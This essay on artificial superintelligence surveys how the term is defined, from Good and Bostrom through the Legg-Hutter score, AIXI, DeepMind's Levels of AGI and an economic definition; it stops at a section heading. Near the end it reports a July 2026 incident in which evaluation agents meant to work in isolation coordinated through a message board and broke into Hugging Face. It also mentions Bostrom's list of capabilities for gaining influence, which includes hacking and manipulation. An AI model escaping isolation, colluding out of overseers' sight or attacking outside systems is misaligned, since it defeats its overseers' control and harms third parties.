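# Artificial superintelligence: how the category is defined, which capabilities are listed for it, and what is known about each

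## The three categories of AI and the capabilities listed for the third

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would be far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Introductory accounts usually present it as the last of three categories. The first, narrow AI or artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), performs one task or a limited family of tasks, however well. A standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. The second, artificial general intelligence (AGI), would do most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person. Definitions of AGI vary, and researchers disagree about whether any system has reached it. No system is generally accepted as a superintelligence. *What is artificial superintelligence (ASI)?*, a TechTarget explainer for business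 readers, gives only fictional examples: HAL 9000, R2-D2 and the assistant program in *Iron Man*.

The terms for the three categories of AI come from people who were asking different questions over about forty years, though the categories look like a single scheme. Some of the confusion about what a superintelligence could do comes from these separate origins.

### Where the terms come from

The British statistician Irving John Good described the third category decades before the other two had their present names. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones in turn. He called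 the result an "intelligence explosion". The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Fifteen years later, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) introduced two terms that writers still confuse with the three categories of AI. Weak AI, in his usage, is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because they let psychologists test hypotheses precisely. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer is itself a mind and literally understands things. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols, and he follows them so well that his written answers pass for a native speaker's. Searle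 argued that the man still understands no Chinese, and that neither does a computer running the same rules. Some critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did everything in his head, he would be the whole system and still understand no Chinese.

Searle's argument is about understanding and has little to do with how well a machine performs. A program could outperform everyone at every task and still fail his test. Conversely, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), notes that a conscious machine with the abilities of an ordinary person would be strong AI and AGI but not superintelligence.

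"Narrow AI" and "AGI" came into use partly because "strong" and "weak" AI already had other meanings. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for machines with broad, human-like ability and paired it with "narrow AI", which in 2005 he defined as machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human intelligence on specific tasks. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives two reasons for disliking this usage: the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which is an odd description of Deep Blue, and Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew the title would annoy people and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

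Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase before Legg, in a 1997 paper on future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take the place of human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Because his definition includes systems that rival the brain and systems that surpass it, the earliest known use of the term did not draw the line that the three categories now draw between AGI and ASI.

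The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. It could be one digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998), a version he posted to a mailing list the same year, adds a human brain with extra circuitry. Artificial superintelligence is therefore, strictly speaking, one variety of what Bostrom defined. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are much worse than one person at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation.

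Most later writers use the wording from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Erler and Müller (2025) quote in *AI as IA*, a chapter on using AI to enhance human abilities. The book defines superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. This definition omits the earlier list of fields and replaces "the best human brains" with "humans". Taken literally, that is a lower standard, because it is easier to exceed people in general than to exceed the best of them. Bostrom offered the wording as tentative, and "greatly" probably makes up most of the difference, but anyone testing a system against the definition would have to decide which people to compare it with.

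It is unclear who first grouped ANI, AGI and ASI together. In *What Is Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)?*, an explainer on the technology site Built In, Lyons-Cunha writes that experts have charted AI's progress through these three stages since the field began. That cannot be right as stated, because the field took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College and the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997.

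Specialists have still not settled the vocabulary. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Its compilers found people using "strong AI", "AGI" and "human-level AI" inconsistently and interchangeably, and judged that "strong AI" had been losing favour as "AGI" gained ground. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, also criticise this blurring and propose four categories instead of three. Their fourth, "ultraintelligence", is a level beyond superintelligence defined by the capacity to improve its own architecture. Good used the word differently, treating self-improvement as a consequence of ultraintelligence rather than part of its definition.

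### Breadth and height

The three categories of AI differ in two ways, although people often picture them as steps on a single scale. AGI can do a wider range of tasks than narrow AI, while ASI differs from AGI mostly in how far it outperforms people. A superintelligence needs both the wide range and the higher performance.

Narrow AI, the lowest of the three categories, has no upper limit on how well a system performs its task. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than any scientist, and AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. In his 2014 book, Bostrom calls such programs "domain-specific" superintelligences, and Erler and Müller include Deep Blue and AlphaZero among them. A system that did most cognitive tasks, including chess, about as well as an ordinary person would rank one category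 above Deep Blue, even though it would lose to Deep Blue at chess every time.

Goertzel writes that no real intelligence is totally general, but that some are more general than others. In a technical paper, he defined the generality of an intelligence separately from its degree. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since made a table using the same two measures.

Chatbots fit the three categories poorly, though most explainers class them as narrow AI. TechTarget lists them there with translation programs and self-driving cars. Lyons-Cunha counts processing language as one of narrow AI's specific tasks and holds that no existing system has come close to leaving the category. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also class generative AI as narrow. On a page that IBM updated in July 2026, Bergmann and Downie still apply "narrow" to nearly all current AI. They argue that a large language model (a program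 that learns from huge amounts of text) can do only things adjacent to its main task, predicting the next word in a sequence.

Calling language models narrow because they only predict the next word is a weak argument. Next-word prediction is how developers train the model, whereas the classification is supposed to depend on what a system can do. Deep Blue was narrow because it could only play chess, not because it only evaluated positions. A model trained to predict the next word can write essays and working code, translate, and converse on almost any subject. In an earlier IBM explainer, Mucci and Stryker (2023) are inconsistent on this point. They describe current AI systems as relying on pre-programmed algorithms and unable to learn new skills, but a few paragraphs later they credit ChatGPT with writing poems, scripts and music.

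The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argue that AGI already exists, as Bergmann and Downie report. In their view, generality is the essential feature of AGI, and today's language models have it because they can discuss and do a very wide range of things. They hold that general intelligence should be judged on many separate measures, not with a single yes or no. Critics answer that a wide range of abilities is not enough if the model is unreliable, for example if it can write code but the code often fails. The neural-network researcher Yann LeCun adds that language models have no common sense, no lasting memory and no experience of acting in the world.

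Both camps are describing a system that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Researchers often call this uneven profile "jagged", and none of the three categories fits it. "Narrow" seems the worse fit for chatbots because it ignores their range and groups them with chess computers, but it doesn't imply, as "general" does, that they match a person at everything.

### What people list for superintelligence

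Explainers usually list capabilities as well as defining the category. TechTarget expects a superintelligence to surpass people in problem-solving, decision-making, social skills and creativity, improve its own intelligence, be available at any hour, including on holidays, write and debug software quickly, and take over human tasks "from solving mathematical problems to defusing bombs". Mucci and Stryker list thinking skills beyond any human's, superior creativity, self-improvement, round-the-clock availability, and speed and precision with any amount of data. They also imagine it deploying robots to defuse bombs and explore the deep sea. Lyons-Cunha adds emotional understanding, treats autonomous self-improvement as a defining trait, and describes superintelligent robots used for disaster response, deep-sea work and bomb disposal.

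All three lists include bomb disposal, so they probably have a common source. Their agreement is evidence of what articles of this kind contain, but poor evidence that three sets of writers reached the same conclusion independently. None of the lists includes an argument that the capabilities follow from the definition. TechTarget attributes the benefits it lists to speculation by researchers and scientists.

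Bostrom's 2014 book has a list of a different sort. He asked which tasks would matter strategically, that is, which ones would help a system gain influence over the world, and he used the word "superpower" for excelling at one of them. He named six:

- intelligence amplification: improving its own intelligence or that of other systems
- strategizing: planning and forecasting in pursuit of distant goals
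- social manipulation: modelling people and persuading them
- hacking: finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems
- technology research: designing advanced technologies and the route to them
- economic productivity: doing intellectual work that earns money

A full superintelligence would have all the capabilities on the list. The list does not include round-the-clock service or robots, though a machine that excelled at persuasion and earned money could presumably pay people to do physical work. The list and the explainers both include self-improvement, problem-solving and some form of social skill. The explainers also mention hacking and manipulation, but as dangers, in separate passages from the benefits.

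Some lists include consciousness, but Bostrom deliberately left it out of his definition. His December 1997 draft (Bostrom 1997) gives the definition without mentioning consciousness. By August 1998 he had added a sentence leaving open whether a superintelligence is conscious and has subjective experiences. In the 2014 version he also leaves open whether it has qualia, the felt quality of experience. He explains that subjective experience might matter greatly for moral questions, but that the book is about the causes and consequences of superintelligence.

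TechTarget, by contrast, implies that a superintelligence would have to be conscious, though probably not on purpose. It lists self-awareness and consciousness among the capabilities of AGI and then gives ASI all the capabilities of AGI. It also calls both categories "strong AI", and its use of Searle's term may well explain why it includes consciousness. Mucci and Stryker mention self-awareness only as a concern. Lyons-Cunha comes closest to Bostrom, writing that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily be sentient, though she also quotes the psychiatrist Ralph Lewis, who thinks a sentient one would be much better able to form its own goals. If Lewis is right, consciousness would affect how such a system behaves, but it would still not be a test of whether the system is superintelligent.

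### Sorting the list

Some of the remaining items are part of the definition, so a system without them would not be a superintelligence. Others follow from being software, so even quite unintelligent programs have them. The rest require something that intelligence alone cannot supply. In the table, "definition" means Good's and Bostrom's definitions unless another is named.

| Capability | Explainers that list it | Definitions that include it | What it rests on |
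|---|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning and problem-solving | TechTarget, Mucci and Stryker, Lyons-Cunha | Good; Bostrom | The definition |
| Creativity | All three | Bostrom, as scientific creativity; Good, by implication | The definition |
| Social skills | TechTarget; Lyons-Cunha, as emotional intelligence | Bostrom, in 1998 | The definition |
| Self-improvement | All three | Good, as an inference; El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, for ultraintelligence; draft US legislation | The definition, if Good's inference holds |
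| Speed | All three | None by name | Being software |
| Round-the-clock work | TechTarget, Mucci and Stryker | None | Being software |
| Copying | None | None | Being software |
| Autonomy | Lyons-Cunha, for self-improvement; the others as a danger | Draft US legislation | Goals, and access to the means of acting |
| Reading emotion | Lyons-Cunha | None by name; social skills come nearest | A reliable signal of what others feel |
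| Action in the physical world | All three | None | A body, or control of machines |
| Working without a connection | None | None | Hardware on site |

Self-improvement is the least well-supported capability on the list. Good inferred it by comparing his machine with "any man however clever", but single individuals do not design modern machines. Bostrom mentions in the 1998 paper that a new chip took about 400 engineers. A system could surpass each of them and still fall short of what they do together, so it could meet Good's definition without being able to design its own successor. Running many copies might make up the difference, but that depends on hardware as well as intelligence. Lyons-Cunha goes well beyond Good in saying that the system refines its algorithms "exponentially", because Good's definition doesn't specify a rate.

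The explainers omit copying, which is strange because it may matter more than any other consequence of being software. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom points out that once someone has built one artificial intelligence, the marginal cost of another is near zero, apart from the hardware to store it, so artificial minds could quickly become very numerous. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane make the related point that much of what a person knows dies with that person, whereas a model can immediately pass on what it has learned. Round-the-clock availability, which two of the three explainers list, is the least informative item in the table, because cash machines have it too.

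Speed is a harder case. Bostrom's 1998 text mentions a distinction between weak and strong superintelligence (a third use of those two adjectives, unrelated to Searle's). Writers generally use "weak superintelligence" for a human-like mind that runs much faster than a person's, and "strong superintelligence" for one that is also better in quality. By this usage, speed could be enough to make a superintelligence if the mind was already as broad as a person's, which rules out fast but narrow software such as a spreadsheet.

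The last four rows contain the lists' largest claims and have the least support in the definitions. A system might answer every question better than any expert and never act unless asked, so autonomy depends on how people set it up and what they connect it to. Reading emotion looks like a social skill, and Bostrom's 1998 definition includes social skills, but being better at reading faces helps little if faces do not reliably show what people feel. Physical action was disputed before ASI entered the discussion. Bergmann and Downie observe that definitions of AGI limited to cognitive tasks drop robotics as a requirement, while the psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen as one of his tests. Bostrom's phrase "cognitive performance" fits the definitions limited to cognitive tasks.

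None of the three lists includes operation without a network connection, nor does Good's definition or Bostrom's. A few of the examples seem to presuppose it. Lyons-Cunha writes of spacecraft that make decisions in real time near distant planets, where a signal to Earth and back would take too long, and robots in the deep sea have a similar difficulty. But these examples concern the computer's location. Bostrom's definition allows a superintelligence to consist of networked computers, so it would include a system that stopped working, or at least stopped being superintelligent, if it lost its network connection.

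## The view that superintelligence is the upper part of a scale of ability

Good and Bostrom both wrote as though intelligence came in amounts. On this view, people occupy one part of a long scale, an AGI would be at roughly the same level, and a superintelligence is any system well above that level. Calling a system superintelligent is then a claim about quantity, like saying that something is hotter than an oven. Temperature can be measured with a thermometer, but supporters of this view have spent some twenty years looking for a comparable way to measure intelligence.

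### Room above the human level

The simplest evidence that AI can exceed human ability comes from narrow AI. Chess programs have kept improving since Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human ability, at least where many systems work together. They suggest that the supply of compute (the amount of calculation available) or diminishing returns on adding more will eventually stop progress, and there is no obvious reason for either limit to fall exactly at human level.

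Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which exceed human ability in different ways. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom estimates that a mind running ten thousand times faster than a person's could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and its thinking is of vastly higher quality. By 2014 Bostrom was willing to treat firms and research communities as collective intellects of a sort, which he had refused to do in 1998. They still fall short of superintelligence because he set the threshold far above every existing cognitive system.

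Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the other two, so they differ in what each can do directly. The quality form is the hardest to argue for because it requires thoughts that no person could have, however long they took, while the other two require only more of the thinking that people already do. Bostrom relies on a comparison with other animals, whose limits have little to do with speed. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would still not do algebra. The comparison is good evidence that minds can differ in quality, but it can't establish that a higher quality than ours is possible.

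*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects earlier definitions, including one by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The definition does not specify what this distance would be measured in.

### Legg and Hutter's score

IQ cannot provide a scale for superintelligence because a score only places a person within a group. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter point out that some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the comparison group would change constantly as technology improved. They wanted an absolute measure, so they reviewed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others and reduced them to an agent's ability to achieve goals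 in a wide range of environments.

To make their definition of intelligence exact, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar whenever it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after several rounds and change its guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this scheme, and the agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and cap the total reward in each at 1.

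There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have equal weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A fairly complicated polynomial fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but the expected answer on every intelligence test is 10, so a preference for simplicity is already part of what people mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter measure complexity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string generally has no description much shorter than itself.

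The score of an agent π is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. A toy case with only three environments gives the idea:

| | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity K | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
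| Weight 2^(−K) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | |
| Specialist's expected reward | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.575 |
| Generalist's expected reward | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6375 |

The specialist gets 0.5 from its perfect result in A and only 0.075 from B and C together, for a total of 0.575. The generalist gets 0.3 from A, 0.225 from B and 0.1125 from C, for a higher total of 0.6375. Legg and Hutter intended their measure to reward breadth in this way. They observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

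*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to set how much success in each environment should count. The objection has some force, because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations of the same data. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent that applies the razor properly should do better on average, but someone who cares mostly about complicated environments, such as economies or living bodies, has no reason to adopt their average.

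### The agent with the highest score

The score grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, an idealised agent defined so that it gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and gives simpler environments exponentially more credence. After each observation it updates these credences by Bayes' rule, which lowers the credence of hypotheses that predicted badly. It then calculates the expected reward of each possible course of action, averaged over all the hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best one. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because an unfamiliar action is worth trying whenever the knowledge it brings is likely to lead to enough reward later.

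An agent with the highest average score can still do worse than others in some environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. A player wins each note by saying yes and loses it by saying no, until the thirteenth round, when the man shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player says yes and dies, while a less intelligent one who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. AIXI would presumably die too. The claim is only that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all the environments together, given their weights.

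Nobody can build AIXI, however much hardware they have. Finding K for an environment would require checking whether any shorter program produces the same environment, and some of those programs run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones. It is still possible to approximate from below by trying more programs for longer. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) uses this approach to turn the score into a practical test. Genewein and colleagues warn that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing compute for steady gains in intelligence.

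The report treats AIXI as the top of the scale, with ASI somewhere below it and AGI lower still. It compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but does not show how to build them. Training a large model to predict text from the whole internet can be seen as a rough, practical version of AIXI's universal prediction, and adding planning would bring the model closer to AIXI. If so, next-word prediction is a much less narrow training task than some of the explainers suggest. The report describes these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive, and lists continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as weaknesses of current models.

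### An arbitrary choice inside the score

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to pick a reference machine, in effect a programming language, to fix K. Suppose a different reference machine needs three bits instead of two for environment B in the toy case, and the same number as before for A and C. B's weight falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The specialist now scores 0.55 and the generalist 0.525, so the specialist ranks as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

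Legg and Hutter anticipated the worry about the choice of machine. A program on the new machine can imitate the old one, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K, a fixed number of bits that they say is small for reasonable machines. That is enough for many uses of K, but not for this one, because each extra bit of K halves the weight, and in the toy case one bit reversed the order.

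Hutter himself later helped to show how much the scores depend on the weights. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take an AIXI set up for one machine and describe an environment in which its first move leads to zero reward forever, while any other first move leads to full reward forever. If the weights put 99.9% on this environment, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999. Similar constructions can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

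*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a predictor with a badly chosen machine makes a limited number of extra mistakes, whereas AIXI has no such guarantee. The difference arises because an agent's actions affect what it observes. Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which AIXI starts out believing that any departure from a set routine leads to the lowest possible reward forever. AIXI then follows the routine as long as the routine yields more than a negligible reward, so it never learns that the belief is false.

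The obvious reply is that these machines are perverse, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should be considered "unnatural". A definition of a natural machine would greatly improve the score, but no one has found one. One attempt looked for a stable ranking of machines by how easily they imitate each other and found that none exists. Another idea is to require a short translator between any candidate and some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Some of the bad machines also have short translators. For example, a machine that keeps AIXI in its routine until its expected reward falls to one in a thousand needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

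A better reply is that a superintelligence might be ahead of people on every task they care about, in which case it would rank higher under any weights and the choice of machine would not matter. In the toy case, an agent that scored 1.0, 0.95 and 0.95 would beat both the specialist and the generalist under any weights. The tasks must be restricted because no agent is ahead of another across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that, for any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes its rivals. Genewein and colleagues mention restricting the set to tasks "of current and future human interest" as an option, and they say that they do not use the score literally. The scale therefore survives the objection, but only relative to human interests. That is probably enough for asking whether something could be far better than people at what people value.

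### Levels of AGI

The score has no practical test, so DeepMind researchers have also built a scale directly on comparisons with people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known by its subtitle *Levels of AGI*, rate systems by performance and by generality. They give these examples:

| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
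|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
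| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence; none yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill. For English writing, that means adults fluent in English. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. The chatbots of 2023, for instance, wrote short essays at the Competent level but were Emerging at most tasks. Those ratings are now old, and Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

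Morris and colleagues do not require physical abilities for AGI or ASI, though they think such abilities would make a system more general. They do require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They rate autonomy on a separate scale of six levels, from no AI to a fully independent agent. A more capable system makes more of these levels possible, but people still choose which one to use.

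For the top level, the paper also suggests abilities that no person has: decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from large volumes of data, and communicating with animals. Morris and colleagues reason that a system with a skill people lack must outperform everyone at it. This is also true of a Geiger counter, which detects radiation that people cannot sense. Such abilities add range to a system that already meets the standard on ordinary tasks, but they are poor evidence that a system meets it.

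The grid's definition of ASI, Level 5, only requires a system to exceed people, while Bostrom's required a mind that greatly exceeds them. A system slightly better than the best person at each of most cognitive tasks would count. Morris and colleagues expect "most" to mean a very high percentage of tasks, but they don't give a figure or propose a benchmark.

Critics have concentrated on the grid's columns, which divide systems into narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to this two-way split and propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. This complaint seems fair, because most of the systems people argue about fall in between. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Morris and colleagues for the point that a real system's abilities may be jagged. *Measuring Progress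 Toward AGI* (2026) treats the grid as a first step and adds a framework based on the components of human cognition. It says that existing benchmarks do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. Both gaps matter at least as much for ASI as for AGI, since nobody can say that a system beats 100% of people without knowing how well people do.

### DeepMind's bar

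Genewein and colleagues require much more of an ASI than Level 5 does. They define AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, with the technology and textbooks available in 2010. They compare a group of this size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably do better than such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 20,000 people, it would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the ASI would have to do better in about one year.

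They give several reasons for setting the bar there. A single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, as today's chatbots do, which makes it unclear whether to compare it with a person or an organisation. Comparing it with the best that any organisation could do avoids the question. The definition specifies 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on what people can do would otherwise keep moving. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it, but they could not do that in ten years with 2010 technology. The last reason is that ASI should be a clear step above AGI, which a system marginally better than one expert would not be.

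DeepMind's standard also fixes a weakness in Good's argument, which is that a machine could outthink any single engineer without outthinking the hundreds who design a chip together. A machine that meets the standard outperforms those hundreds too, so its ability to design machines follows from the definition and doesn't have to be inferred. However, nobody could ever run the comparison that the standard describes.

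The report considers other definitions. One would call a system superintelligent when it does as well alone as it does with a large group of people, so that human help adds nothing. The report calls this "human obsolescence" and notes that it might set the bar a good deal higher, because people who work with AI may stay useful far into the range of ASI. It also objects to the implication, because even if people could contribute no thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. With a lower bar, the report accepts that a system as good as human experts across a broad set of tasks, but no better, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. Such a system would fall between the report's definitions of AGI and ASI, and the report does not name it.

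### Better than any mix of people

A definition from economics also compares AI with combinations of people. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models firms that can hire people, AI systems or both. Each worker has a profile of abilities, and an AI is superintelligent if it "dominates the convex hull of human capabilities". The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of people's profiles, so the AI must be better than any mix of people.

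Imas and colleagues use an example to show why the mix of skills matters. A coder has a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer has the reverse. Firms need both skills, so the model combines them with a harmonic mean, which is low if either skill is low. A coder or a writer working alone rates 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills and rates 5. An AI with a skill of 4 in both rates 4, more than twice as high as any individual. Anyone who tested it against people one at a time would conclude that it had surpassed them, even though the team still rates higher. Imas and colleagues call what the team has "mosaic intelligence", and link their view of organisations to Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence.

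Their requirement for ASI is stricter than beating every team. An AI with a skill of 6 in both abilities would rate higher than any mix of these workers, whose best possible rating is 5, but it would not dominate the hull, because the coders are better at coding. To dominate the hull, it has to exceed the best person in each ability separately. This avoids the difficulty with the Legg-Hutter score, since nobody needs to decide how much each ability counts, but someone has to decide which abilities go on the list.

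One of the abilities on their list is coordination, which determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows. In the example, the ideal firm has six members when coordination is 0.75 and about 174 when it is 0.99. Above 1 there is no ideal size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. The example counts an AI as superintelligent only if it passes this threshold and exceeds every person in coding, writing and coordination. When AI has just crossed that line, human specialists in the example still have jobs because they are worth hiring at a low enough wage. So superintelligence in this sense does not imply the human obsolescence that the DeepMind report considered as a definition. The authors admit that the formula behind these numbers is a little "ad hoc", and they stress that the results are not forecasts.

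These definitions are less independent than they look, because Legg helped to write the 2007 definition, the Levels grid, the DeepMind report and the economic model. They all treat ASI as a region on a scale, but this agreement reflects one line of research. Within it, the measure of ability has changed several times, from a score over all environments to a comparison with individual people and then with organisations.

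### What digital systems gain, and what limits them

None of this shows that anyone can build a system in the upper part of the scale. The DeepMind report's main argument that this is achievable is a list of six advantages that digital systems have over brains. They can take in and give out information very quickly; a current language model reads several books in seconds. With more hardware, they can think faster or along more lines at once. Their working memory can be far larger than a person's. They can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while running. People can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause, back up and restart the copies. Copies can share what they learn directly, for instance by averaging the changes that each one's experience makes to the model.

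Unintelligent programs have most of these advantages too. Genewein and colleagues argue that each advantage grows as hardware improves, while brains stay as they are. People also benefit from faster computers, but AI systems benefit much more, so the gap between the two should widen.

The authors mention some disadvantages of digital machines. Brains use analogue computation, which could in principle take less energy. The authors also report an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people think well partly because they communicate so slowly. Because people can take in and express only a little, they have to build compact models of the world and of each other, and a machine with a very fast connection may never need to. The authors answer that models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they are unsure whether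 this is enough.

How much copying helps depends on whether the copies can work together, and the evidence so far is mixed. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which systems of several language-model agents failed on 41–87% of tasks because the agents misunderstood each other, lost context in handovers, and checked work poorly. In other tests, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. They also cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation set up a message board, and about 700 of them broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of organisation, since the agents abandoned their task and acted on false beliefs about how the evaluation would grade them. The incident is also evidence that hundreds of agents can already coordinate, so the poor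 results in earlier tests may be a poor guide to what copies will manage later.

The report also states that an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and lists six kinds of limit. Physics limits how fast signals travel, how efficiently a computation can use energy and how much information fits into a space. The physical world runs in real time, so an experiment that can't be simulated has to run at the pace of the process it studies. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make. Imprecise measurements and incomplete knowledge limit both prediction and control. Some problems need more computing than anyone could supply, although this is often true only of the worst cases, and approximate answers can be good enough. Finally, there are questions that no procedure can answer, including the one that makes AIXI impossible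 to build.

The authors concede that these limits reveal little about which particular feats an ASI could achieve. The limits don't settle whether it could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate and wildlife of the pre-industrial world. The time that physical processes take is probably the limit that would matter soonest. A trial of a treatment for ageing has to wait for people to age, however quickly its designer can think, unless someone can simulate a human body well enough to skip the trial.

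## The view that the category is mistaken

The scale of ability is based on the premise that one mind can be far above another overall. Some critics reject that premise and say that "superintelligence" has no definite meaning. Others accept a definition and argue that nobody could build a system that meets it, or that such a system would matter much less than its name suggests. Writers often treat these arguments as one, but they support different conclusions and sometimes conflict. For example, a proof that superintelligence is impossible needs a definition of it, so critics who call the word meaningless can't use such a proof.

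### Many kinds of intelligence

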